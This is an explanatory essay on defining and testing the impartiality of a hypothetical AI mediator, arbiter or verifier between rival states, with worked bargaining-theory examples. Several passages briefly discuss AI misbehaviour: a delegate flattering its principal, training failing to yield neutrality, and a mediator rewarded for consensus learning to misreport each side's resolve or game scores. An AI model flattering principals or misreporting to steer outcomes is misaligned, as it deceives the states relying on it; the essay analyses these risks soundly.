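# Specifying and testing the impartiality of an AI broker between rival states

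## What an AI broker between rival states would do

An AI broker is an AI system that serves two or more rival parties at once by helping them reach a deal, settling a dispute between them, or checking that each is keeping its word. The parties it serves are its principals, which in this case are states. People have long done this work, as when a third country hosts talks, a panel of arbitrators rules on a border, or an international agency sends inspectors. As far as is publicly known, no two rival states have yet bound themselves to an AI that does any of it. So far there are proposals, some tools that help human mediators, and a growing use of AI to advise one side only.

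Impartiality has several competing definitions. As a rough start, it means that the broker should not favour a state because of which state it is. A government that suspects the broker of favouring its rival has little reason to use it, however clever the broker's proposals are.

### Three roles in one example

Two invented states, A and B, are building large data centres, the warehouses of specialised chips on which companies train and run AI. A's data centres draw 6 gigawatts of electricity and B's draw 3. Each government fears that the other will gain a military lead from its build-up. Neither will stop alone, but both would prefer a limit that binds them both to an open race, and they are willing to discuss a joint ceiling of 12 gigawatts for the next five years. If the talks fail, the race continues. The outcome each state expects from that race is its disagreement point, and any deal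 has to offer it something better.

A mediator helps the parties reach a deal but cannot impose one. An AI mediator would ask each government in private what it needs most. A might care about keeping the sites it already has, and B about room to grow. The AI would then search for packages that both prefer to the race and propose them.

Suppose they sign a treaty that sets extra rules for any single site above 500 megawatts. A year later, B builds two 300-megawatt halls on neighbouring plots, with separate power lines. A calls this one site and B calls it two. An arbiter reads the treaty, hears both governments and gives a ruling they agreed beforehand to accept.

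A verifier examines evidence, such as satellite pictures, electricity records and chip inventories, and reports whether each state is keeping to the limits. It can go wrong by flagging a state that has complied (a false alarm) or by failing to flag one that has cheated (a miss).

The harm a biased broker does depends on its role. If a mediator's proposal favours A, B can refuse it, although the first proposal may still shift the talks towards A's position. An arbiter's ruling is binding, so B would break its word by refusing it, even if the ruling was biased. If a verifier repeatedly reported violations that B had not committed, A would have a pretext for leaving the treaty. If it repeatedly missed A's violations, A could cheat while being certified as compliant.

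### Proposals, and how feasible their authors think they are

The most detailed designs for all three roles are in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper describes six technologies, roughly in order of how achievable they look with present methods. Automated negotiation is second, arbitration third, and confidential verification last.

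In the negotiation design, each party has an AI delegate that openly represents its side, learns what it wants, and checks back with it when something important comes up. A separate, neutral system talks to all the delegates, hears private information without passing it on, and looks for deals that every party will think well of. A trusted third party would run the neutral system or, where the stakes are higher, cryptography and published code would replace trust in an operator. No design can entirely prevent parties from sometimes gaining by misleading the neutral system. Forethought thinks that people can experiment with this now on small matters, such as the office thermostat, but that the security needed for high-stakes use does not exist yet. No one has yet worked out how to make a delegate pursue its principal's real interests instead of telling the principal what it likes to hear.

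In the arbitration design, before any dispute arises, the system reads the contract, states how it interprets the key terms, and asks the parties to confirm that reading. That step alone might have prevented A and B's argument about the two halls. If a dispute does arise, the system collects documents, interviews each side, models how the case looks from several standpoints, simulates a debate between those standpoints where they disagree, and issues a judgement with its reasons. A dissatisfied party can pay for a fuller automated review, then for human auditors, and can finally go to court.

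Forethought believes current language models can manage basic versions of most of this, but sees several obstacles to the rest. The models' judgement may not be good enough when the stakes are high. They lack a way to handle conflicting digital evidence about physical events, which is what A and B would send. The full version also needs a level of fairness and neutrality that is not attainable today. This last point is an informed opinion with no measurement behind it, but it comes from people who want the technology built, so it probably doesn't reflect hostility to the idea. Forethought adds that even a neutral system would need time to earn enough trust before anyone accepted its rulings as binding when the stakes were meaningful. The design also relies on ordinary courts as a backstop, but no court can force either rival state to comply.

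For verification, the two parties jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it must answer. The auditor goes through all of one party's data, asks for whatever seems to be missing, and reports its conclusions and how confident it is that nobody restricted its access or tried to distort its findings. The operator then deletes the data. B could therefore learn that A is under its limit without learning what A's data centres are doing. Forethought considers this technically difficult because the useful versions must be very reliable. One of the first projects it suggests is a system that tries to tell whether the environment it is looking at is real or counterfeit.

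The worry about counterfeiting is reasonable when the parties are states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. Its goal is for verification and enforcement to make a violation many times costlier, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. It is also extremely hard, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust to do the checking, and the openness that inspection now requires could expose national secrets. That paper proposes building the trusted third party into the AI chips themselves, inside enclosures that can resist tampering by a determined state. States would then have less to take on trust, but a person or a model would still have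 to interpret the treaty, for instance to decide whether two halls are one site.

People who work in mediation tend to want something more modest. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held a workshop with the Doha Forum for more than 45 mediators and technology experts. The resulting report, *AI and the Future of Mediation* (Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds), argues that the most credible role for AI is to support work that a human mediator controls: pulling together scattered information, translating, exploring scenarios and monitoring signed agreements. The participants' main worries were trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. The report recommends AI tests designed specifically for mediation, and starting with a narrow pilot of a tool for simulating scenarios.

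Dialogue Action's *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025), which drew on consultations with mediators, officials and technology companies, raises a deeper objection. It argues that the parties to an armed conflict rarely decide simply by weighing gains against losses, and that much of a mediator's work is changing how they relate to each other. If so, a machine that finds the best available package has solved the smaller part of the problem. The objection seems strongest for civil wars and weaker for A and B, whose talks about gigawatts look more like arms control, though fear and pride affect arms control too.

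*SoCRATES* (2026) tested language models as mediators in simulated disputes and scored how far each one moved the parties towards consensus. The best model averaged a gain of 34.4, and the weaker group scored between 15.7 and 21.0. Average gains ranged from 41.3 in transactional disputes to 16.6 in disputes inside organisations, and general ability did not translate directly into skill at mediating. Models have improved since the middle of 2026, so the scores may already be out of date. They also measure only whether the parties moved closer together, so a mediator could score well by persuading the same side to give way every time.

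### What is in use now

AI is already used in peace work, mostly in the supporting jobs that the CSIS workshop favoured. The University of Birmingham's *A new kind of peacemaker* reports on several cases that practitioners presented at a 2025 forum in Stockholm. The company Hala Systems has used AI to analyse satellite images and combine data for ceasefire monitoring in Yemen and Ukraine, which is the closest of these cases to a verifier's work. In Sudan, more than 6,500 people took part in a dialogue through AI-assisted platforms.

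CSIS has built a tool to help with mediation. According to Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025), researchers trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties, and on news articles about each side's negotiating stance, to look for common ground between Russia and Ukraine. In the *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator*, a user drags items from a menu of 20 into a draft treaty. Marks under each item show who supports it, who opposes it and who might negotiate. Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe each have a running score, shown against a red line that marks the least that party would accept. If the designers set one party's red line too low, the tool will keep presenting deals that are bad for that party as acceptable.

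The closest existing system to an AI arbiter between states is the AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association and its international arm, AAA-ICDR (2025), introduced in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. It applies past decisions and a standard rulebook to the facts, and a human arbitrator then reviews the outcome, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). By March 2026 it had not issued an award. AI arbitration therefore has almost no track record, even between private firms with human review and the backing of courts.

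Governments also use AI to prepare their own side for negotiations. On 27 November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's special representative for foreign investment and economic cooperation, told journalists that AI helps in preparing for international talks. The fullest account is from a Russian state news agency, ПРАЙМ's *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026). Dmitriev said one can load data into a model, ask what an agreement would look like, and then ask how to make it reflect the Russian position more fully and with better arguments. He added that people must always check the output. A Ukrainian report, 24 Канал's *Переговорщик Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения* (2026), took him to mean a peace deal with Ukraine. That is a natural reading given his part in those talks, though in ПРАЙМ's version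 he spoke only of an agreement, "for example a diplomatic one".

This is advice to one side, the job that Forethought assigns to a delegate. Nobody expects an adviser to be neutral, and Ukraine's negotiators could ask their own model the same question from their side. But a good adviser takes the asker's point of view, which would be a defect in a broker, and developers have built today's assistants mainly to help whoever is typing.

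### How a language model is made

Most of these designs assume that the broker would be a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR*, a survey of out-of-court dispute resolution, says that such tools produce text from patterns learned in training and from what the user supplies. Developers train the models in two stages.

The first is pre-training, in which developers gather an enormous quantity of text and have the model repeatedly guess the next word. After each guess, the training procedure slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to make the right word a little more likely next time. The model learns grammar, law and history from the text, without anyone typing in facts or opinions, and it also picks up the habits of the people who wrote it. If most of the available accounts of a border war come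 from one side's newspapers, the model becomes more likely to tell it that side's way.

After pre-training, a model only continues text, so it may well answer a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People write examples of good answers, or compare two answers and mark the better one, and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Other models now do much of the rating, following written guidelines. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a state with powerful AI might reassure its rivals, notes that such techniques sometimes fail to produce the behaviour developers intended. A company can therefore train a model to be neutral between A and B and still not get a neutral model.

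The prompt is everything the model receives when it is used: standing instructions, the treaty, the documents each side has filed, and the question. It does not change the model's weights. A and B can both read the prompt and negotiate every line of it. They cannot read or negotiate the weights in this way, because the weights are numbers in which no expert can simply look up a preference for A. The weights may also come from a company based in A.

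### Where partiality can enter

There are five places to look, and the example of A and B shows each of them.

1. **The rule for dividing the gains.** Under the joint ceiling of 12 gigawatts, equal limits would give each state 6, so A could build nothing more while B doubled. Limits in proportion to present size would give A 8 and B 4, and both could grow by a third. Either rule sounds fair when its beneficiary explains it. A flawless model would still have to apply one of them.

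2. **The training.** Both stages can leave a model inclined to judge one state more kindly than another on the same facts. In an early test of eight models, most of them long since replaced, CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* found that all eight recommended more escalatory responses to the United States, Britain and France than to China. It also found some models more escalatory overall than others, and thought differences in training data and post-training the likely cause.

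3. **The language and identity of the asker.** A's lawyers and B's lawyers may put the same question in different languages and get different answers. In Yemen, as the University of Birmingham reports, models built for the local language exposed subtleties that generic tools missed, so a generic broker might simply understand one side better. It may also side with whichever government happens to be consulting it.

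4. **The evidence.** If A has a free press and publishes its electricity data while B does neither, a verifier will see far more of A's conduct. It might then catch A's small breaches and miss B's large ones. Or it might treat B's silence as a sign of guilt. A verifier with no preference between the two states could make either mistake.

5. **The way several views are combined.** Talks often have more than two voices. Suppose that five smaller states join the treaty, and that one of them objects to a clause the other four like. A mediator that drafts a common text has to decide how much of the objection survives. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss a language model system designed to help people with diverse views find common ground, and any system of that kind faces the same choice. It can produce a text that most of the group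 likes by leaving the dissenter out.

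## Choosing what "impartial" should mean

A and B could both sign a clause requiring an impartial broker and then quarrel over every ruling, because "impartial" covers several requirements and a broker can meet one while failing another. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that true political neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, partly because people judge it subjectively and partly because training data, algorithms and users all introduce bias. The paper describes eight ways to approximate neutrality, each with its own trade-offs. Unlike the general public, states writing a treaty can agree in advance on the approximation they will accept.

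### Five definitions

Symmetry requires that exchanging the two states' names in a case exchanges them in the broker's decision and changes nothing else. Formally, *f*(σ*x*) = σ*f*(*x*), where *x* is the case, *f*(*x*) is the decision and σ exchanges the names. Bargaining theory has an axiom of the same name. For example, if the broker treats B's two 300-megawatt halls as one site, it must do the same when the halls belong to A. Symmetry need not make peace any less likely. In the model in *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015), two disputants start with identical prospects. Averaging the best unequal plan with its mirror image then gives an equal plan that keeps the peace just as often.

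A symmetric rule can still favour A every time. The rule "in doubtful cases, the state with more computing capacity wins" is symmetric, because swapping the names A and B doesn't change which state wins. But A is the state with more capacity, so the rule decides every doubtful case in A's favour.

Blindness would exclude that rule if the parties had listed capacity as irrelevant. It divides each case into relevant facts *r* and listed irrelevant facts *z*, such as names, languages and forms of government, and requires the same decision whatever *z* is: *f*(*r*, *z*) = *f*(*r*, *z*′). The list is hard to write because a fact can be irrelevant to one question and important to another. B's form of government has no bearing on whether two halls are one site, but it may well affect how far to trust electricity figures that B's government publishes about itself.

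Equal procedure concerns the inputs to a decision. Both states get the same number of pages, the same hours, the same access to evidence and the same right of reply. For each such item *j*, the amount *t* given to A equals the amount given to B, or *t*ⱼ(A) = *t*ⱼ(B). Anyone can check this from a log. It works badly when the broker gives both sides a hearing but takes only one side's case seriously. A mediator can give two people equal time and then summarise one story sympathetically and the other coldly. *Disputing neutrality when mediation empowerment is perceived as bias* examines a real hearing in which both disputants had a turn to tell their story, and one still accused the mediator of bias.

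Equal approval relies on the judgement of people on each side. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposed it for chatbots under the name "maximum equal approval". On a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on both sides.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made this formal. Its method first discards any answer if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier. The method then picks the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval rates. Suppose three draft rulings score 70% and 30%, 55% and 52%, and 40% and 40%. The 40/40 draft has no gap, but it is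 discarded because the 55/52 draft gets more approval from both sides. Of the two left, the 55/52 draft has the smaller gap, so it is chosen.

They tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. Participants rated AI answers, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both conservatives and liberals. Answers that gave each side a short paragraph averaged 0.68 with conservatives and 0.69 with liberals, and were the best-balanced choice on 60% of the issues. On average, approval fell by less than 10% when an answer presented both sides instead of taking the participant's side. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval fell by 26%. One participant wrote of school vouchers that there were "not two sides of this coin".

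This is encouraging, but the participants were rating text that had no consequences for them, whereas a state that loses a ruling may have to shut down a data centre. Reviewers may also misreport their approval strategically, a problem that an anonymous survey mostly avoids. If the broker adjusts its rulings until approval is equal, B's government can tell its reviewers to disapprove of everything until the rulings shift in its favour. And some disputes have only two possible answers. If "one site" scores 70/30 and "two sites" scores 30/70, both have a gap of 40 points, so the definition doesn't determine which to choose.

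Equal accuracy requires the broker to be right equally often about each state: P(correct | A's conduct) = P(correct | B's conduct). Testing it requires cases with known answers, so it suits a verifier better than a mediator. It can also hide a serious bias. Suppose the broker is right in 90 of 100 cases about each state, but in all ten mistakes about A it misses a real violation, and in all ten about B it reports a violation that didn't happen. Its accuracy is equal, but its errors all favor A, which gives B a strong reason to leave the treaty. Testing a verifier therefore requires measuring its false alarm and miss rates separately for each state.

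### One ruling under all five

Suppose the arbiter rules that B's two halls are one site. The ruling passes every name-swap test anyone tries. Each government then shows it to a panel of its own lawyers and engineers, and 70% of A's reviewers and 30% of B's call it fair.

| Definition | Conclusion | What else A and B would need |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Pass | Nothing |
| Blindness | Pass for names, open for the rest of the list | Tests that vary language, form of government and so on |
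| Equal procedure | No conclusion | The log of the hearing |
| Equal approval | Fail, unless every more balanced ruling is worse for both sides | Approval figures for the other possible rulings |
| Equal accuracy | No conclusion | Many cases with known answers |

The 40-point gap does not by itself show that the broker is biased. Stray and colleagues cite the "hostile media effect", the well-replicated finding that people with strong views see even-handed coverage as slanted against them. Losing a case presumably has a similar effect. One way to test this is to show the same reviewers the mirrored case, in which A owns the halls and loses. If approval flips to 30% among A's reviewers and 70% among B's, it depends on who wins. If it stays at 70% and 30% even though B has now won, B's reviewers distrust the broker whatever it decides. Their distrust would be a serious obstacle to using the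 broker, but weak evidence against the ruling.

The gap could also point to a problem that the swaps missed. Perhaps the arbiter counts neighbouring halls as one site whenever the same owner holds the land under them. This passes every name swap, but if the government owns all the land in B, the rule will apply to nearly all of B's clusters and few of A's. B's reviewers would notice this at once, so it would be a mistake to ignore approval, even for an arbiter.

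A and B should probably use a different definition of impartiality for each role. Symmetry is a sensible minimum for all three, since it is hard to think of a good reason for a broker to fail it. A verifier should also meet a standard of accuracy for each state, and an arbiter should meet a standard of procedure. Equal approval fits the mediator best, because its proposals achieve nothing unless both sides accept them. For the other two roles, a large gap in approval is a reason to investigate but should not overturn a decision on its own.

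### Which differences between states are relevant

Symmetry and blindness both depend on an earlier decision about which facts may affect the outcome. Past violations are the hardest case. Suppose inspectors caught B with an undeclared hall three years ago, and the verifier now inspects B twice as often as A. This can still be symmetric, because the mirrored case swaps the two states so that A has the undeclared hall, and the verifier passes the symmetry test if it then inspects A twice as often as B.

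The states will argue about which records belong in the file. B may say that A broke an earlier treaty, and A may reply that a previous government did it. B may have intelligence, never confirmed by any joint body, about a hidden site in A. Each side will want a definition of "violation" that covers the other's worst episode and leaves out its own.

Even an agreed record can mislead, because closer scrutiny finds more breaches. Suppose states A and B each have 50 sites, a fifth of them in minor breach. Inspectors visit 10 of A's sites and 20 of B's, and on average they find two breaches in A and four in B. B's record now looks twice as bad, which seems to justify the extra visits, although the two states behave identically. Dividing breaches by inspections corrects for this, giving a rate of one in five for both.

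The treaty should name the bodies whose findings count, set when a finding expires, and measure violations per inspection. It should also limit how a state's record can affect its treatment. If B has the worse record, inspecting it more often seems fair. But requiring less evidence to convict B than to convict A seems unfair, because an innocent B would then face more false accusations as well as more visits.

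A and B should settle all this, including the list of relevant facts, before they know what the first dispute will be about. Stray and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people should choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. States can't forget who they are, but agreeing early can have a similar effect, because a rule that A proposes in the first year may be used against it in the fourth.

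Critics have long argued that treating parties with unequal power equally preserves the inequality. Stray and colleagues take this criticism seriously but give three replies. First, equal approval gives a minority the same weight as a majority, which already helps many weaker groups. Second, openly favouring one side would drive the other away from the shared source. Third, the two sides often disagree about which of them is more powerful. The first reply also applies well to a small state B facing a large state A, because B's approval counts as much as A's regardless of population. None of the three helps much if A can threaten B outside the talks.

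### Impartial between parties, not neutral about facts

Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, defines neutrality as taking no position on a disputed topic, presenting each view sympathetically, giving each an equitable amount of space, and letting the reader decide. This definition may suit an encyclopaedia, but an arbiter or a verifier can't use it because it has to reach a conclusion.

An impartial broker can find entirely against A, as long as it would have reached the same finding against B on the same evidence. It would be a mistake to aim for an AI that changes nobody's mind because, as Stray points out, such a system would have to hide important information or lie whenever the truth was likely to persuade someone.

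The distinction answers much of the charge of false balance, the complaint that a neutral party treats an aggressor and its victim as equally to blame. Suppose A shells a town in B, B fires back, and the broker reports that "both sides exchanged fire". The report sounds neutral but helps A by leaving out who started the fighting. Symmetry instead requires the broker to report "A attacked B" in this case and "B attacked A" in the mirrored one.

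Equal approval is more exposed to the charge. A's public will dislike a finding that A attacked, so the answer with the most balanced approval may be a vague sentence about shared responsibility. Stray and colleagues chose questions of value for their study and left disputes of fact to future work. They expect their method to favour accuracy anyway, because people object when the other side's case is misleading. That hypothesis looks doubtful in a war, where each government may control what its own reviewers have seen. It is safer to settle facts by evidence and use approval only for the parts that involve judgement.

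The objection is harder to answer when it concerns the terms of a settlement. If A seizes a province and the broker proposes dividing it equally, A gains half a province by using force. The broker can propose this even if it describes the invasion accurately and would offer B the same terms for the same invasion. Only a choice of baseline helps, such as a clause that measures gains and losses from the borders on a date before the war. The baseline has to come from the parties or from international law, and training a fairer model cannot supply it.

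### The case for a biased mediator

All of this assumes that impartiality is the right target. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) makes the strongest argument that it is not, using a model of a mediator that reports on one side's willingness to fight. Bias here means a preference about who gets what, so an unbiased mediator wants only to avoid conflict.

Kydd's model has two parties, here called A and B. In the paper's illustrative example, they are dividing something worth 1, of which A currently holds 0.6. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.4 and incurs a cost of 0.3, so A would much rather keep what it has. Only B knows its own cost of fighting, which lies between 0 and 0.4. If that cost is below 0.2, B prefers fighting to the present division. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights. Without a mediator, A's best choice is to offer B 0.55, which leaves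 a 12.5% chance of conflict.

Suppose a mediator has a private hint, correct 60% of the time, about whether B's cost is high or low. If A believes that B's cost is high, so that B will probably back down, it offers only 0.50. If A believes that B's cost is low, it offers about 0.58. When the hint is that B's cost is high, the mediator estimates a 20% chance of conflict if it reports honestly and about 3% if it reports the opposite. A mediator who wants only peace will therefore always warn that B is ready to fight, and A, understanding this, will ignore the warning.

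To be believed, the mediator must also want A to do well. A gives its own share a weight of 1, and an unbiased mediator gives it 0. In an example where conflict harms the mediator as much as it harms A, Kydd's formulas require a weight between about 0.78 and 1.38, so the mediator has to care about A's share nearly as much as A does. Below that range, the mediator would exaggerate B's resolve in order to secure peace, and above it, the mediator would understate B's resolve so that A doesn't concede too much.

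Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent a warning to Argentina's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. "Why are you telling me this?" Galtieri replied. "The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig openly sympathised with Britain. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin visited Belgrade while Russia was warning that NATO was preparing a ground invasion. Serbia saw Russia as a friend and gave way. Kydd acknowledges that others dispute this reading of the Serbian case.

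The claim covers only one thing that mediators do, and doesn't apply to interpreting treaties or counting chips. Honest reporting doesn't always make peace more likely. With the numbers above, the chance of conflict is 20% after one report and 5% after the other, which averages to 12.5%, the same as with no mediator. The risk falls when A would otherwise have conceded nothing and a believable warning persuades it to make a concession.

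In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) prove that a mediator whose information comes only from the parties cannot improve on direct talks about resolve or the costs of war, whatever its leaning, because B has a reason to lie to any mediator whom A would believe. They also note that an unbiased mediator who knew B's true cost, and had no preference between war and peace, could report it credibly. The credibility problem in Kydd's model therefore comes from the mediator wanting peace too much, and favouring A is only one way to offset that.

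Other theorists have found further ways around the problem. Hörner and colleagues find that when military strength is uncertain, an unbiased mediator can prevent war as effectively as an arbitrator with the power to enforce decisions, provided the mediator keeps secrets and can commit to walking away in some cases. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, argue that mediators from democracies are more credible because their press is more likely to expose a deception. In a later paper, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, Kydd finds that a mediator biased toward one side is ineffective at building trust, but that caring about a reputation for honesty can make up for a limited amount of bias or indifference.

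The evidence from real conflicts is mixed. Kydd cites work by Patrick Regan in which neutral interventions were associated with longer conflicts than biased ones. *Who Brings Which Peace?* (Svensson 2009) argues that neutral mediators tend to hurry an agreement at the expense of its quality, while biased ones make sure it protects their side. *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* (Beber 2012) argues that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, and that the mediators most likely to succeed are the least likely to volunteer. If so, the historical record underrepresents the mediators most likely to succeed. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (Menninga 2024) finds particular advantages in having several mediators, some leaning toward each side.

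A mediator's access to independent information may matter more than its bias. Fey and Ramsay report estimates by Burcu Savun in which the predicted chance of success rises from 1.4% for mediators with no outside information to 39.7% for those with a lot. How a mediator acts also seems to matter separately from where its sympathies lie. According to Carnevale and Choi's *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes*, a mediator closer to one side can still be effective, especially if it acts even-handedly.

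### Does an AI with fixed reporting rules escape?

In a footnote, Kydd sets aside an older family of models in which the mediator is "an automaton" that takes in messages and issues instructions by rule. To keep the parties honest, the automaton must sometimes let a conflict happen even after receiving enough information to prevent it. No human diplomat who wanted peace would do that, so no party would believe a diplomat's threat to do it. An AI whose rule is "report what the evidence shows, whatever the consequences" might be such an automaton. If A and B could both confirm that the rule was in force, A would have no reason to suspect a well-meant lie.

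So an AI could escape the problem in principle, but this is harder in practice. The parties can read the rule but not the model's weights, so they can't easily confirm that the model follows the rule. Developers could also recreate Kydd's peace-loving mediator by accident, because rewarding a model for bringing simulated parties closer together rewards it for warning each side that the other will fight. The AI also still needs its own evidence, such as satellite pictures or power readings. These can show what B has built, but they are much weaker evidence of what B would risk to keep it.

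A and B might avoid part of this problem by using Forethought's pairing of a neutral system with a delegate for each side. The shared broker would report the evidence under a fixed rule, and each delegate would read the same evidence. If A's delegate also concludes that B won't back down, then under Kydd's model A will believe it, provided the delegate actually pursues A's interests.

A fixed rule would be hardest to keep when the shared broker was about to report that B was weak and everyone involved could see that the report might start a war. Someone would want to stop the report. If the operator can do that, A has to judge every report by what the operator wants. The operator is a person or a government that prefers peace, so Kydd's problem returns in full.

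## Choosing a rule for dividing the gains

Even an honest broker with good evidence needs a rule for dividing the gains from a deal. If A and B accept the joint ceiling and each keeps what it has already built, 3 gigawatts of new capacity remain to divide. The main rules economists have proposed for such cases all treat the two parties symmetrically, but they give different answers.

### The bargaining problem

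Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, reduced a negotiation to a feasible set and a disagreement point, and gave trade between two nations as one example. The feasible set *S* contains every pair of payoffs that some agreement could produce. The disagreement point is also a pair of payoffs, *d* = (*d*_A, *d*_B). A bargaining solution is a function *F* that picks one point, *F*(*S*, *d*), from the feasible set.

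The payoffs are utilities, numbers that express how much a party values an outcome, including its attitude to risk. Let *x* be A's share of the new capacity, so that B gets 1 − *x*. A's utility is *x*, and B's is √(1 − *x*), which makes B more risk-averse. A quarter of the capacity gives B a utility of √0.25 = 0.5, half the utility of the whole, so B values a guaranteed quarter as much as a coin toss for all or nothing. A would need a guaranteed half to value it as much as the same toss. At first, both fallbacks are zero, meaning that each state values a deal that gives it none of the new capacity the same as the open race.

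*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) points out that two negotiations with the same payoffs and the same disagreement point get the same solution, however else they differ, and that critics have attacked the theory for this. Who started the race or broke the last treaty matters only if it changes a payoff or the disagreement point.

### Five axioms

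Theorists usually judge a rule by its axioms, the properties it has in every case.

Pareto efficiency requires the rule to choose a point on the Pareto frontier, where neither state can gain without the other losing. If the rule picks *u*, then *S* contains no other point *v* with *v*_A ≥ *u*_A and *v*_B ≥ *u*_B. Here, any deal that allocates all 3 gigawatts is efficient.

Symmetry means that if exchanging the two states' payoffs leaves *S* and *d* unchanged, both states get the same payoff, *F*_A = *F*_B. This is weaker than anonymity, which is bargaining theorists' term for the name-swap condition that A and B would want from a broker. The four rules below satisfy both conditions.

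The reason for scale invariance is that utility has no natural unit or zero. Replacing *u*ᵢ with *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ is positive, should change the numbers that describe the solution but not the deal itself. If λ is this transformation, then *F*(λ*S*, λ*d*) = λ*F*(*S*, *d*). Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, compare it to weighing a cake in pounds instead of kilograms.

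Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing options that would not have been chosen doesn't change the outcome. If *T* is part of *S* and *F*(*S*, *d*) lies in *T*, then *F*(*T*, *d*) = *F*(*S*, *d*). Nash argued that two parties who think a bargain fair should be willing to promise in advance not to pursue some of the others.

Monotonicity means that better opportunities should not leave either state worse off. In its strong form, if *S* is part of *T*, then *F*ᵢ(*S*, *d*) ≤ *F*ᵢ(*T*, *d*) for both states. Individual monotonicity is a weaker condition that requires this inequality for a state only when the new options leave the other state's best possible payoff unchanged.

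### Four rules for one dispute

Nash's rule is to pick the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains, (*u*_A − *d*_A)(*u*_B − *d*_B). For A and B the product is *x*√(1 − *x*). Setting its slope to zero gives 2(1 − *x*) = *x*, so *x* = 2/3, and A gets 2 gigawatts to B's 1. The total limits are then 8 and 4 gigawatts, the same as if they were set in proportion to the states' present sizes, although the calculation does not use those sizes.

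Nash proved that no other rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and independence together. The proof can be followed on the example. If we multiply A's utility by 1.5 and B's by √3, the chosen point becomes (1, 1), and every feasible pair adds up to at most 2. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose pairs also add up to at most 2. In that larger set, efficiency and symmetry allow only (1, 1). Independence implies that (1, 1) must also be chosen from the smaller set, and scale invariance implies that the original point must be chosen in the original units.

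The drawback of Nash's rule is that it violates monotonicity, so adding options can leave one party worse off. Kapeller and Steinerberger give a case in which the rule first awards each party 0.7. After new options are added and none are removed, the awards become 0.8 and 0.65.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept Nash's other axioms but replaced independence with individual monotonicity, and again exactly one rule satisfies them all. Each state's best case, *a*ᵢ, is the most it could get while the other still receives at least its fallback. The rule gives each state the same fraction of its best possible gain, (*u*_A − *d*_A)/(*a*_A − *d*_A) = (*u*_B − *d*_B)/(*a*_B − *d*_B), and makes that fraction as large as possible. Both best cases here are 1, so *x* = √(1 − *x*). That gives *x*² + *x* − 1 = 0 and *x* = 0.618, or about 1.85 gigawatts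 for A.

Dropping independence has a drawback too. Suppose engineers find that B's grid could never power more than 40% of the new capacity. That limit is above the 38% B was going to get, but it lowers B's best case to √0.4 = 0.632, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now gives A 76.6% and B only 23.4%. Nash's rule still gives B a third. I would not call either answer absurd, which is roughly why the dispute over this axiom has lasted.

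*Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) introduced the egalitarian rule, which gives both states the same gain in utility, *u*_A − *d*_A = *u*_B − *d*_B, and makes that gain as large as possible. The rule satisfies symmetry, independence and strong monotonicity, but not scale invariance. In some unusual feasible sets it is efficient only in the weak sense that no alternative makes both states better off. With both fallbacks at zero, the equation is again *x* = √(1 − *x*), so A's share is 0.618.

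The utilitarian rule maximises the sum *u*_A + *u*_B. The slope of *x* + √(1 − *x*) is zero when √(1 − *x*) = 1/2, so *x* = 0.75 and A gets 2.25 gigawatts. The rule is efficient, symmetric and independent of irrelevant alternatives, but neither scale-invariant nor monotonic. It also does not use the disagreement point, so without an added condition it can leave a state worse off than if the talks had failed.

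| Rule | Efficiency | Scale invariance | Independence | Monotonicity | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.667 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Yes | Yes | No | Individual | 0.618 |
| Egalitarian | Weak | No | Yes | Strong | 0.618 |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | Yes | No | 0.750 |

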